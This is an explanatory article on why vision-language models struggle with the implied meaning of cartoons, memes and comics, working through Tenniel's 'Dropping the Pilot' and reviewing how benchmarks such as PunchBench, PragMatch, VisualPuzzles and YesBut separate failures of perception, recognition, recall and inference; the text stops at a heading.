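# Commonsense and cultural knowledge as a bottleneck in AI understanding of images

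## Why the meaning of an image can lie outside it

Many images, such as political cartoons, allegorical paintings and internet memes, have an *implied meaning*, which is what their makers want to convey beyond what the picture literally depicts. To understand it, a viewer usually needs *background knowledge*, which is any relevant fact or convention that the image does not show. Without it, a viewer can see the picture perfectly well and still miss the point. People who share the knowledge hardly notice that they are using it.

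Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, miss the point in much the same way. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey research on memes, cartoons and comics in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*. They observe that a model may correctly name everything in a picture, such as a house on fire or a court in session, yet miss the metaphor, the joke or the people it is aimed at. The cause is less clear. The model may never have learned the relevant fact. It may have learned the fact from text but fail to recall it when shown a drawing. Or it may have everything it needs but fail to combine it. Each fault calls for a different remedy. Listing everything a viewer needs to understand one picture helps show how these faults differ.

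### "Dropping the Pilot"

On 29 March 1890 the British satirical magazine Punch published a drawing by John Tenniel under the title "Dropping the Pilot". With the names removed, the caption in Hachette Learning's *Dropping the pilot*, an article for history students, describes a man walking down a ladder from a ship towards a rowing boat while another man watches from the ship. *Dropping the Pilot*, a German school worksheet by Wiesmann (2012), labels more of the detail, including the crown and uniform of the man on deck, the ship's rail, the cannon, and the pilot's clothes of the man on the ladder. Pupils are to write down what they see before they explain it, with the warning "Do not interpret too much on this step". This is difficult because viewers can see a cap and a heavy coat in the drawing, but need prior knowledge to recognise them as a pilot's.

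Neither man's name appears in the drawing. The man on the ladder is Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the German Empire since 1871. The man at the rail is the young emperor, Wilhelm II, who had forced Bismarck to resign earlier that month.

The cartoon also relies on an old convention that a country is a ship steered by whoever governs it. German History in Documents and Images' *Dropping the Pilot* uses the same convention when it describes Bismarck leaving the German "ship of state" after almost 20 years at the helm. A maritime pilot is an expert who comes aboard to guide a vessel through difficult water. Readers in 1890 had recently met this metaphor in the news. Word Histories' *How a cartoon popularised ‘to drop the pilot’* (2018) traces the phrase, which means to abandon a trustworthy adviser, to a report in the *Leeds Mercury* two days before the cartoon that the emperor had "dropped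 his pilot" before mastering the chart. Wilhelm reportedly used the image too, announcing that the post of officer of the watch on the "Ship of State" had fallen to him.

A viewer has to connect these pieces by inference. If Germany is the ship and Bismarck its pilot, and the emperor has just dismissed him, then the picture shows a country parting with its most experienced guide while a young man takes over. Judging whether that is a mistake takes a further inference. Ships routinely drop their pilots once they reach open water, so a sailor might conclude that Bismarck's work was done. The verses that Punch printed with the cartoon suggest that it was a mistake. In them the pilot leaves "Whilst yet waves surge and skies are overcast", "impetuous youth" has its own ideas about steering, and the new helmsman may hit a shoal or wish the old pilot back. Even so, the poet leaves the outcome to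 the gods, and the drawing reportedly pleased both the emperor and Bismarck.

Such verses provide what the French critic Roland Barthes called "anchorage". In *Rhetoric of the Image*, Barthes (1977) argues that every image allows several meanings, and that the words beside it steer the reader towards some of them and away from others. One of his examples is an advertisement for preserves that shows a few fruits scattered around a ladder. The picture could suggest a poor harvest without its caption, "as if from your own garden". Tenniel's title works in a similar way. The English title implies that somebody dropped the pilot, while the usual German title, *Der Lotse geht von Bord* ("The pilot leaves the ship"), makes the emperor's part less obvious.

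Each missing ingredient can lead to a different misreading. Someone who thinks the man is climbing *up* the ladder gets the meaning backwards and sees a ship taking on an expert. Someone who sees the scene correctly but recognises neither man may take it for an old sailor going ashore, or at best for a comment on some ruler and some adviser. A viewer who can name both men but has not heard about the resignation might suppose that the chancellor has been inspecting the fleet. A viewer who knows the men and the event but not the ship of state metaphor will understand the subject but not the setting, and may decide that Bismarck left Germany by sea.

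A viewer can also know all the relevant facts and fail to connect them. Such a viewer would correctly report that this is Bismarck, that he resigned in 1890 and that pilots guide ships, but would not infer that Germany may have sent away a man it still needs.

### Commonsense, cultural and event knowledge

This example involves three kinds of knowledge. *Commonsense knowledge* is everyday knowledge of objects, people and social norms that most adults share, for example that a man going down a ladder towards a boat is leaving, and that a ship in bad hands is in danger. *Cultural knowledge* is knowledge of symbols, works, people and customs that a particular community shares. It includes the ship of state and Palinurus, the helmsman in Virgil's *Aeneid* who falls asleep at his post and goes overboard. The *Punch* poet contrasts him with the ever-wakeful Bismarck. *Event knowledge* is knowledge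 of the particular, often recent events that an image refers to, in this case Bismarck's dismissal.

Where one of these kinds ends and another begins depends on the viewer. Barthes shows this with an advertisement for Panzani pasta, a photograph of packets, tomatoes, onions and peppers spilling out of a string bag. To understand it literally, a viewer needs to know little more than what an image is and what a tomato, a string bag and a packet of pasta are. The open bag suggests a trip to the market to anyone from a society where people shop that way. The red, green and yellow suggest Italy, but Barthes regards this as specifically French knowledge, based on tourist stereotypes, and thinks an Italian would barely notice it. The arrangement also recalls still-life painting to viewers familiar with the genre. Readings of one picture therefore differ with the viewer's "practical, national, cultural,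 aesthetic" knowledge.

The art historian Erwin Panofsky made a related point about Leonardo's *Last Supper*. The lecture slides *Power of Images. Visual Sources in Humanities* report his remark that the painting would convey only "an excited dinner party" to someone from a culture without the story. For many Europeans of Leonardo's day, the story was about as familiar as the table. "What most adults share" therefore depends on where those adults live, and a test of commonsense knowledge written in one country can be partly a test of cultural knowledge for people in another.

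The borders between these kinds of knowledge also shift over time. Bismarck's dismissal was news in March 1890 and is now history, and an educated viewer may be expected to know Tenniel's drawing of it. Laurence Clark drew a new version for the *New Zealand Herald* in October 1990, which is reproduced in the German History in Documents and Images archive entry *Dropping the Pilots*. In it, De Gaulle, Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill leave the German ship while Chancellor Helmut Kohl looks on at ease. A reader needed event knowledge to see that the subject was German reunification, and cultural knowledge of the older cartoon to see why four wartime leaders, all dead by then, were climbing off a ship.

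Different types of image require these kinds of knowledge in different proportions. Allegory depends mostly on cultural knowledge. Panofsky (1997) explains in *Meaning in the Visual Arts* that, in the older European tradition, a woman holding a peach personifies truthfulness and a man with a knife is St Bartholomew. A viewer could not work out that a peach means truthfulness from common sense or from knowledge of current events. Topical satire needs event knowledge and usually also relies on a convention, as Tenniel's ship does. A comic strip about two nameless flatmates and a sink full of dishes may need only commonsense knowledge, while a meme often depends on a joke format that is familiar in one online community but unknown in neighbouring ones.

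### How a vision-language model handles a picture

A typical VLM has two main parts, an *image encoder* and a *language model*. The image encoder is a neural network that divides the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Developers often train it on captioned images so that pictures with similar content produce similar vectors. A small connecting network then converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model processes them together with the user's question and produces its answer one fragment of text at a time, calculating which fragment is likely to come next. Some developers instead train a single model on text and images together from the start.

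The vectors for Tenniel's cartoon may carry information about a moustache, a ladder and the look of a Victorian engraving. The fact that Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck is stored in the language model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The model learned it mostly from the many pages of text where "Bismarck", "resigned" and "1890" occur together. To use that fact, the model has to get from a drawn face to the name, or to some internal equivalent of the name, and it has no directory in which to look the face up. A model can therefore answer a typed question about Bismarck's resignation correctly but fail when given only his portrait.

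A model that learns from text picks up errors along with facts. For example, Wiesmann's worksheet dates the cartoon to 20 March 1890, nine days too early, and according to Word Histories, the *Oxford English Dictionary* does the same. A model also has no facts to recall about events after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data end, however good its image encoder is. If it is shown a cartoon about last week's resignation, it has to guess from older knowledge unless a user or a search supplies the news.

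So many books and websites explain famous pictures like "Dropping the Pilot" that a model could recognise the cartoon and repeat the standard explanation without working anything out. Although the cartoon illustrates well what understanding requires, it is therefore a rather poor test of whether a model understands.

### Four steps and a bottleneck

The route from picture to implied meaning divides into four steps.

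- *Seeing* is registering what is on the page: objects, written words, postures and positions, including whether a man is going up a ladder or down it.
- *Entity recognition* is working out which particular person, character, place, work or thing the image shows.
- *Recall* is bringing up a fact the model learned in training about something it has recognised, such as Bismarck's dismissal or the use of a ship to stand for a state.
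- *Inference* is combining what is seen with what is known to reach the implied meaning.

Misidentifying an object can invalidate the interpretation built on it. Panofsky observed that if the saint's knife is really a corkscrew, the figure is not St Bartholomew, however much the viewer knows about the apostles. He separated the natural subject of a picture (thirteen men at a table) from its conventional subject (the Last Supper), but treated recognising the scene as the Last Supper and knowing the story as one step. That is reasonable for a human art historian, but a VLM can do one without the other, because its ability to match a face to a name and its knowledge of the facts attached to that name may come from different training data.

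The steps are a way of sorting errors and need not correspond to separate stages inside a model. Later steps can also influence earlier ones. For example, a viewer who has recognised the emperor will find it much easier to guess who is on the ladder.

A *bottleneck*, in this setting, is the step whose repair would raise success most. Suppose that a model explains a cartoon correctly only if all four steps succeed. Its success rate is then a product:

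P(success) = P(seeing) × P(recognition) × P(recall) × P(inference)

Each factor after the first is the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Here are two imaginary models, with invented numbers:

| | Seeing | Recognition | Recall | Inference | Success | Success with perfect recognition | Success with perfect inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 90% | 80% | 41% | 68% | 51% |
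| Model B | 95% | 90% | 90% | 53% | 41% | 45% | 77% |

Both models score 41%, so they rank equally on a leaderboard. Teaching them to recognise more faces would greatly improve Model A but do little for Model B, which struggles with inference. A developer can't tell from the score alone where a model is weak, because many different sets of four numbers have the same product.

Real scores are even harder to interpret. Blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right, and Liang and colleagues warn that a model can also reach a correct label by exploiting recurrent surface patterns, without being able to explain what the image means. Marking an answer right or wrong therefore doesn't prove that all four steps worked or show which one failed.

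The bottleneck also depends on both the model and the set of images. A model that has trouble recognising politicians' faces won't have that problem with the flatmates and their dishes, where there is nobody to recognise. Fixing the weakest step also changes the bottleneck. Once Model A recognises everyone, its weakest step is inference, and further work on faces gains nothing.

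## How tests separate missing knowledge from weak inference

Experimenters don't have a table of probabilities for a real model like the one for Models A and B, so they change one thing about the input at a time and compare the scores. The usual baseline is a *closed-book test*, in which the model gets the image and the question but no search and no added facts. Experimenters can then remove something, such as the image, or add something the model may lack, such as a name. In an *oracle condition*, they correctly supply one missing ingredient.

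### Removing the image

The simplest change is to remove the image and keep the question, answer options and scoring the same. This shows whether the question requires the image. If a model can pick the right explanation of a cartoon without seeing it, its success when shown the cartoon is weak evidence that it recognised anyone in it.

Models do surprisingly well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images or videos. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models this way, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six well-known benchmarks. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, trace such results to two causes. Sometimes the wording or the options leave only one plausible answer, and sometimes the question asks for a fact that the language model already knows. The second cause matters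 a good deal for satire. For example, a question about what Bismarck's resignation meant for Germany tests knowledge of history, even when it comes with a cartoon.

These percentages need a correction for luck, because blind guesses sometimes succeed. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses this formula for the share of real performance that survives without the image:

retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

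Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test with the images and 40% without them. Guessing would earn 25%, so the model scores 35 points above chance with the images and 15 without them. It therefore keeps 15/35, or 43%, of its above-chance performance when the images are removed. Comparing the raw scores (40/60) would put that share at two thirds.

Repeating each question also helps to identify lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 tasks with the images and 6.6% without. Without the images, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three. Its passes were mostly lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director.

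A blind test can also understate how much a model can answer without the image. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that a model that answers as if it had the image draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark's wording. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 79% of the questions without images, so its blind score is a poor measure of what it could have guessed.

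Researchers often clean up a benchmark with blind tests, in which models answer the questions without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models got right this way, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. This method overstates how many questions can be answered without the image, because it also removes questions that a model guessed correctly. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75³, or 42%. Luck alone would remove 58% of the questions from a test in which every question needed its image. Yuan and colleagues used a rule less sensitive to luck. They asked five models each question eight times and dropped it only if average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. This still removed 9,465 of 23,250 questions from 18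 benchmarks.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, compare four conditions: image and text together, each alone, and neither. One of their measures is the extra gain from having both:

joint gain = P(correct with both) − the larger of P(correct with image) and P(correct with text)

A good question about a captioned cartoon should have a large joint gain, since neither the drawing nor the words alone should be enough to answer it. But a large gain shows only that the image matters, not whether the model's remaining failures come from recognition, recall or inference. To find that out, experimenters have to add information to the model's input.

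### Supplying a description, a name or a fact

Replacing the image with a written description removes vision from the test. For "Dropping the Pilot", the description might mention an old man in a cap and heavy coat climbing down a ship's side while a young man in a crown looks on. Researchers have done this with *New Yorker* cartoons. If a model can explain a cartoon from the description but not from the drawing, it failed to get some of the information it needed from the drawing. If it fails with both, it probably has trouble with a later step.

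The result depends heavily on who writes the description. A writer who calls something "a pilot's cap" has already done some of the recognising, and one who knows the joke will tend to mention the details that matter and leave out the rest. A description can also lose information. Liang and colleagues report that turning images into text works surprisingly well for understanding humour, but less well for crowded pictures where the joke depends on the layout or a small detail.

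A narrower change is to name the entity, so the model still sees the picture but is also told that the man on the ladder is Otto von Bismarck, and nothing more. If it can then explain the cartoon, that is the best evidence that it already knew about the resignation but could not connect the drawn face to it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) attributes VLM errors in a similar way.

The experimenter next supplies the background fact, here that Wilhelm II forced Bismarck to resign in March 1890. A model that succeeds only at this point either never learned the fact or failed to recall it even when given the name. Asking the model in text, without the picture, why Bismarck left office usually shows which. If the model has the names and the facts and still misses the picture's point, the experimenter suspects weak inference.

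Some hints narrow the search for an answer without adding any fact about the picture. *Eye-Q* (2026), a benchmark of 1,343 picture puzzles whose answers are words or phrases, offers hints such as the answer's length or some of its letters. If a model improves with these hints, that doesn't show whether it lacked knowledge or had some other problem.

### A worked example with 100 cartoons

Suppose a model tries to explain 100 political cartoons under three conditions. All numbers in this example are invented.

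| What the model receives | Cartoons solved |
|---|---|
| Image only | 40 |
| Image and name | 55 |
| Image, name and background fact | 75 |

The model fails on 60 cartoons when it has only the image. When given the name, it succeeds on 15 of them (25%), and the experimenter attributes those failures to recognition. When given the background fact, it succeeds on another 20 (33%), which the experimenter attributes to missing knowledge. The experimenter attributes the remaining 25 (42%) to inference.

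Now suppose the experimenter starts again and gives the background fact first. The model solves 68 cartoons with the image and the fact, and 75 once it also has the name. Missing knowledge now accounts for 28 failures and recognition for only 7, even though the model, the cartoons and the hints are the same as before.

To see why, look at what it takes to rescue each of the 35 cartoons:

| What rescues the cartoon | Cartoons | Blamed on, name first | Blamed on, fact first |
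|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name | 5 | Recognition | Recognition |
| Only the background fact | 18 | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Either one | 10 | Recognition | Knowledge |
| Both together | 2 | Knowledge | Recognition |

The labels of the twelve cartoons in the last two rows depend on which hint comes first. The most important are the ten that the model gets right with either hint. For example, it can identify the scandal from the minister's name, or the minister from the scandal. Because the name alone is enough for the model to produce the background fact, it wasn't missing that fact. Giving the name first therefore classifies these ten more accurately, while giving the fact first overstates how much knowledge the model lacks. Neither label is right for the two cartoons that need both hints, because both steps failed.

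Averaging the two orders would attribute 11 failures to recognition and 24 to knowledge. Running every combination of hints on every cartoon and publishing all four rows is more informative, because the rows can't be reconstructed from the totals for each condition.

The shares also do not rank the bottlenecks. Inference has the largest share in this example, but the multiplication formula from the previous section gives three almost equal chances of success. Perfect recognition raises the score from 40 to 55, so the chance of recognition is 40/55, or 73%. Perfect recall then raises it to 75, so the chance of recall is 55/75, also 73%. The remaining factor, 75%, is the chance that seeing and inference both succeed. Repairing any one of the three alone would lift the score to between 53 and 55. The formula also predicts a score of about 55 for the image with the background fact. The actual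 score of 68 suggests that the background text also helped with recognition.

The 25 leftover cartoons are also doubtful evidence of weak inference, since experimenters assign them to inference only because nothing else worked. In some, the model may still misread the image, for example by seeing the man as climbing up the ladder. Others may have faulty questions. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that none of 12 models could answer. When people checked these, 27.8% had defects such as a wrong answer key or more than one defensible answer. At that rate, about 7 of the 25 cartoons would provide no evidence about inference. Giving people the same cartoons with the same hints would help identify the faulty questions.

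### Leaked answers and memorised explanations

Experimenters can most easily leak the answer through the background text. For a cartoon about Bismarck's resignation, "Wilhelm II forced Bismarck to resign in March 1890" supplies a fact, while "Many feared that Germany had lost its most experienced guide" more or less states the cartoon's meaning. A model that succeeds after reading the second sentence may only be repeating it. Experimenters can check for this by giving the model the background text without the picture. If it still finds the right interpretation, the text reveals too much. As a second control, they can replace the background text with an irrelevant passage of similar length, because any extra text can change how a model answers.

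Multiple-choice options can also inflate scores, because a model can guess correctly. Suppose each of the 100 cartoons has four options and the model guesses whenever it is stuck. If it answers 40 correctly, it solved only 20, since it guesses a quarter of the other 80 correctly. The same correction turns 55 into 40 and 75 into 67. The shares of failures attributed to recognition, knowledge and inference don't change, because the correction shrinks every gap by the same proportion. But this holds only if guessing is equally easy in every condition. If the background text rules out two of the wrong options, half of all guesses succeed, and a model with 75 correct answers solved only 50. Knowledge then accounts for an eighth of the failures instead of a third, while inference rises from 42% to 63%.

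Some benchmarks test directly whether their answer options give away the correct answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a set of visual questions in Polish, includes a condition that removes the question but keeps the image and the options. A model that does well in this condition can choose correct answers without seeing the questions.

If the model only repeats a standard explanation of a famous cartoon, the cartoon still counts among the 40 that it solved from the image alone, as if all four steps had worked. Published tests may also have leaked into the training data. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt made models more accurate, which suggests that they had picked up its patterns, and perhaps some of its questions, during training.

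Cartoons drawn after the model's knowledge cutoff avoid memorised explanations, but they tend to be about new events. The experimenter then has to supply the news or commission new drawings about old events. Experimenters can also alter a famous picture. If Bismarck is redrawn climbing up the ladder and the model still explains that he is leaving, it is probably repeating a memorised explanation.

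### Rewritten captions and mismatched pictures

Models can also use the wording of a caption as a shortcut. *PunchBench* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 images with captions, including cartoons, memes and social media posts. Half of the pairs contain a joke or sarcasm. One caption reads "Why we enjoy flying: plenty of legroom!", and a model might suspect sarcasm from the gushing tone without checking the seats in the image.

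To block this, the researchers used ChatGPT to write two more captions for each image. A synonymous caption changes the words but keeps the meaning, so the right answer stays the same. An antonymous caption, such as "Why we find flying uncomfortable: cramped legroom!", reverses the meaning and therefore the answer. They also took apart captions that contradicted themselves, such as one expressing delight about a disgusting rainy day, because readers could spot the sarcasm without the picture.

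GPT-4o correctly judged whether a pair contained a punchline 81.1% of the time with the original captions, 77.0% with the synonymous ones and 74.4% with the antonymous ones. The accuracy of CogVLM2, an open model, fell from 73.5% to 66.4% and 64.7%. Random guessing would score 50%, so CogVLM2 lost more than a third of its margin over chance with the antonymous captions. Shortcuts therefore inflated the scores but don't explain all of the models' success. Part of the drop may also come from paraphrasing that weakened the jokes, because humour depends on exact wording. People scored 98.3% on a random sample of the questions, so most of the items still made sense to them.

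A model can also pass a sarcasm test by treating every clash between caption and picture as sarcasm. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, test for this with three captions for each of 1,000 images. The first is the original sarcastic post. The second is a literal description. The third belongs to a different but similar-looking image, so it clashes with the picture without meaning anything by it. The model has to say whether each caption is sarcastic. The important measure is how often it accepts the sarcastic caption and also rejects the mismatched one for the same image. These are the results for four small open models without step-by-step reasoning:

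| | Sarcastic caption right | Mismatched caption right | Both right for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7% | 98.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9% | 99.3% | 13.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5% | 85.9% | 50.6% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4% | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| People | 71.5% | 100% | 71.5% |

Three of the models answered "no" to almost every sarcastic or mismatched caption. LLaVA did best, but it got all three captions right for only 19.0% of the images and labeled more than half of the literal descriptions sarcastic.

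A model can detect the difference and still answer wrongly. The researchers also used the probabilities each model gave to the two answers to measure how strongly it favoured "yes". Given a random sarcastic caption and a random mismatched one, Qwen favoured "yes" more strongly for the sarcastic caption 90% of the time. Qwen had the information, but its threshold for answering "yes" was in the wrong place. InternVL did so only 67% of the time, which points to a weaker grasp of the difference. *Chain-of-thought*, in which a model reasons step by step in writing before it answers, raised Qwen's paired score to 38.3%. However, Qwen then called 38.5% of the mismatched captions sarcastic, and it ranked the two kinds correctly only 73% of the time, down from 90%.

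Surface cues had large effects on models' answers. LLaVA's accuracy on mismatched captions fell from 85.9% to 9.4% after the researchers added a few misleading words presented as text from the image. In another case, a model identified the comic contrast between formal clothes and a beach but answered "not sarcastic" until someone added "lol".

Mukhametsharip and colleagues document a serious flaw in PragMatch. The sarcastic captions come from social media, while a language model wrote the literal ones, and the mismatched ones belong to other images. A simple text classifier trained on the captions alone could tell which were sarcastic with 99.6% accuracy. Three of the four VLMs also did better without the image, and removing it raised LLaVA's paired score from 50.6% to 71.6%. The low scores still show that these models judge sarcasm unreliably, but a high score from a future model would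 prove much less because it could come from the style of the captions.

### Scoring an explanation by its parts

Neither benchmark shows whether a model lacked a fact or failed to use it. An explanation in the model's own words can reveal more. Liang and colleagues distinguish explanations that merely paraphrase a joke from those that identify the conflict, analogy or target that makes it work. Markers can also give separate credit for each thing a viewer needs to understand the image, as they do with the checklists in MemeBench, a benchmark of internet memes.

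One of the *PunchBench* cartoons shows Batman waiting for the subway, with the caption "She got it in the divorce." A full explanation has to recognise Batman, recall that he normally drives the Batmobile, and infer that "it" is the car, which he has lost to an ex-wife like any ordinary husband. One model replied that Batman isn't rich enough to afford a Batmobile. It recognised him and recalled the car but made the wrong inference. Another reply, about somebody winning a lighthouse in a divorce settlement, showed knowledge of divorce settlements but mentioned neither Batman nor his car. A right-or-wrong scale would mark both replies wrong, although the errors need different fixes.

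An omission in a model's answer is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than an error. A model may leave out the Batmobile because the car is too obvious to mention, so the marker needs to ask a follow-up question before concluding that the model failed to recall it.

Marking thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so most researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's free-form answers. Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each explanation matched one written by a person, and it marked 47.2% of GPT-4o's explanations of punchlines as correct. To check the judge, they asked three students to compare pairs of explanations from different models, and the students' ranking of the models matched the judge's. This agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o explained jokes better than the other models, but not that 47.2% is the right figure, because a judge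 that is too strict or too lenient with every model can still rank them correctly.

A judge that compares an answer with a single reference may reject a reasonable alternative reading. A judge without the picture can't detect invented details, and Asadi and colleagues found that models could write convincing visual reasoning about images they had never received. If the judge rewards answers for mentioning the right names and dates, hints that supply them will raise the score even when the model still misses the joke. People should therefore grade a sample of answers from every condition.

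### Tests that need a lot of knowledge, and tests that need little

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that models could answer many questions in early visual question answering benchmarks from language patterns alone. Later datasets balanced the answers to make this harder. In 2019, Marino and colleagues introduced OK-VQA, whose questions about photographs required outside knowledge. A-OKVQA, introduced in 2022, required more commonsense reasoning about the scene and less lookup of single facts. Both datasets tested knowledge, but a wrong answer could still come from a failure at any of the four steps.

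Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) instead tried to remove the need for knowledge in *VisualPuzzles*, a benchmark of 1,168 four-option puzzles about patterns, analogies, rules, deductions and spatial relations. Many of the puzzles come from the logic section of the Chinese civil service exam. They kept a puzzle only if someone could solve it with the image, the question and basic common sense. If a model has all the knowledge it needs and still fails, the fault must lie in seeing or inference.

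The researchers also checked whether the puzzles need less knowledge than questions from MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro derives. For 50 puzzles and 50 MMMU questions, GPT-4o listed the facts a solver would need, and people verified the lists. An MMMU question needed 3.9 facts on average, compared with 1.1 for a puzzle. When the researchers quizzed models on these facts, many models knew over 90% of those behind the puzzles, while most knew fewer than 60% of those behind the MMMU questions. Among open models, knowing the facts correlated strongly with success on MMMU (0.8) but less so with success on the puzzles (0.4).

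The answer options also mattered less on the puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode started from the options and eliminated the unlikely ones 70.7% of the time on MMMU, but only 1.7% of the time on puzzles with written options and 27.5% on puzzles with pictures as options.

In April 2025 the best model, o4-mini, solved 57.0% of the puzzles. Among 70 college-level volunteers, the median score was 75.0% and the 5th percentile was 57.5%. The models had trouble with inference even when they knew enough. In a sample of 100 errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, the researchers attributed 56% to reasoning, 21% to perception and 17% to spatial orientation.

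That gap has since nearly closed. *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.5%, and its method raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 61.6% to 75.0%, the human median, without further training. The model writes down the state of the puzzle as data, checks it against the image with cropping and measuring tools, and writes a program to find the solution. The gain therefore comes from both better perception and better inference.

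Success on such puzzles may not carry over to satire. A puzzle includes all the information needed to solve it and usually follows a rule that the solver can check. To understand "Dropping the Pilot", a viewer has to think of the ship of state metaphor without being told it is relevant, and then judge which of a pilot's many associations Tenniel had in mind.

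## Everyday commonsense: comics and scenes that name nobody

An everyday comic requires more outside knowledge than a logic puzzle but less than "Dropping the Pilot". It shows nobody famous and refers to no event, but viewers still have to supply the social norm or ordinary fact that gives it a point. Most adults know these norms and facts, which also appear often in the text language models are trained on. A model that misunderstands such a comic has therefore probably misread the picture or failed to use knowledge it already had. Tests with comics, odd pictures and ordinary scenes mostly support this, although few directly check whether the model had that knowledge.

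### A driver, some ducks and a restaurant

The artist Anton Gudim draws a series of captionless two-panel comics called "Yes, But". The "yes" panel shows an ordinary scene, and the "but" panel shows another that conflicts with it. *Cracking the Code of Juxtaposition* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a driver stops to let some ducks cross the road in the first panel and enters a "Peking Duck" restaurant in the second.

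Neither panel is odd by itself. The joke depends on the commonsense knowledge that stopping for animals is kind and that people go to restaurants to eat. A viewer who combines these facts notices that the driver has just spared several ducks and is about to eat another. The joke is about how inconsistent people's feelings about animals are.

A viewer can misunderstand this comic in several ways. Someone who doesn't realise that both panels show the same person sees two unrelated scenes. Someone who thinks the driver stopped only because the law requires it misses the kindness that the second panel contradicts. The comic also requires a little cultural knowledge, even though it names nobody, because someone who has never heard of Peking duck may think the restaurant is for people who are fond of ducks.

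A model can also know all of this but settle on the wrong associations, such as road safety or wildlife conservation.

### Weird pictures and riddles

*Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) introduced WHOOPS!, an early test built from 500 computer-generated images that are strange by design, such as a candle burning inside a sealed bottle. Models had to explain what was wrong with each image. Human judges accepted 95% of the explanations that people wrote, but only 27% of those from BLIP-2, a VLM trained for the task. GPT-3, a language model that could not see the images, scored 33% with another model's descriptions and 68% with correct ones. Poor descriptions therefore accounted for much of the gap, but GPT-3 still failed on almost a third of the images when the descriptions were correct.

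Bitton-Guetta, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) hid the important detail in the images for *Visual Riddles*, a set of 400 riddles. In one, a person is scratching an arm, and the explanation is a mosquito on the nightstand. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 40% of the riddles from the images and 50% from human-written descriptions. People, who were allowed to use search engines, solved 82%.

The riddles come with two kinds of help: a hint that points to the visual clue, and the text of a web page that explains what the clue means. For a question about a cat's sex, the hint is to look at the colours of its fur, and the web page includes the fact that calico cats are almost always female. Models scored significantly higher with such help. Some failures therefore probably came from overlooking a clue and others from not recalling a fact, although a web page may also come close to stating the answer.

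These scores describe models from 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) shows that commonsense can also mislead models. It tests them on images with unexpected objects, numbers or colours. Most got only around 30% of the colour questions right, although the models tested, such as GPT-4.1, were already old. This kind of error is a particular problem for satire. If an artist draws something absurd and the model reports the usual thing instead, it misses the detail it needs to interpret the joke.

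### Two datasets called YesBut

In 2024 two teams independently turned Gudim's comics into a benchmark, and both named it YesBut. One team was Hu and colleagues. The other was Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *YesBut*. The datasets share an artist but differ in most other ways:

| | Nandy and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,547, made from 283 comics | 348 comics |
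| Images without satire | 1,463 | None |
| Tasks | Detect satire, explain it, choose the missing half | Describe the comic, explain the contradiction, choose its message, choose its title |

Readers need only everyday knowledge to understand most of Nandy and colleagues' comics; the annotators had to consult the internet for only 13.5% of the originals. To enlarge the set, the researchers had the image generator DALL-E 3 redraw individual panels as stick figures, then combined the old and new panels and labelled each result as satirical or not. *SatireDecoder* (2025), which proposes a method for interpreting satirical images, uses this dataset.

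The detection scores are weak evidence of whether models understand satire. A model that always answered "not satirical" would be right 57.4% of the time, and none of the five models did better. Kosmos-2 had the highest F1 score, 59.7%, with an accuracy of 42.6%. (F1 combines the share of satirical images that a model finds with the share of its "satirical" answers that are right.) Nandy and colleagues credit the F1 score to Kosmos-2's superior ability to connect words with parts of an image, but a model would get exactly the same F1 and accuracy by calling every image satirical. All 1,463 non-satirical images contain at least one redrawn panel, so many are presumably jokes that the redrawing spoiled rather than ordinary pictures.

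The models' explanations are more informative than their labels. Nandy and colleagues also collected 119 real satirical photographs with a "Yes, But" theme. GPT-4 labelled 93.3% of them as satirical but correctly explained only 46.2%. Gemini labelled 80.7% as satirical and correctly explained 19.3%. Both models apparently recognized, or guessed, that a photograph was satirical much more often than they could explain why.

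On Hu and colleagues' comics, Claude 3 did best at choosing the message, with 84.1% on four-option questions. The best score for choosing a title was 63.3%. Some of the wrong explanations used real knowledge that had nothing to do with the joke. One comic contrasts the art on top of a latte with the same drink after the lid goes on. Claude 3 interpreted it as a comic about environmental protection because of the plastic lid, evidently drawing on the fact that disposable plastic is a common target of satire. GPT-4 interpreted a comic about how long people really use a disposable razor as a complaint about the razor's quality.

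### YesBut V2

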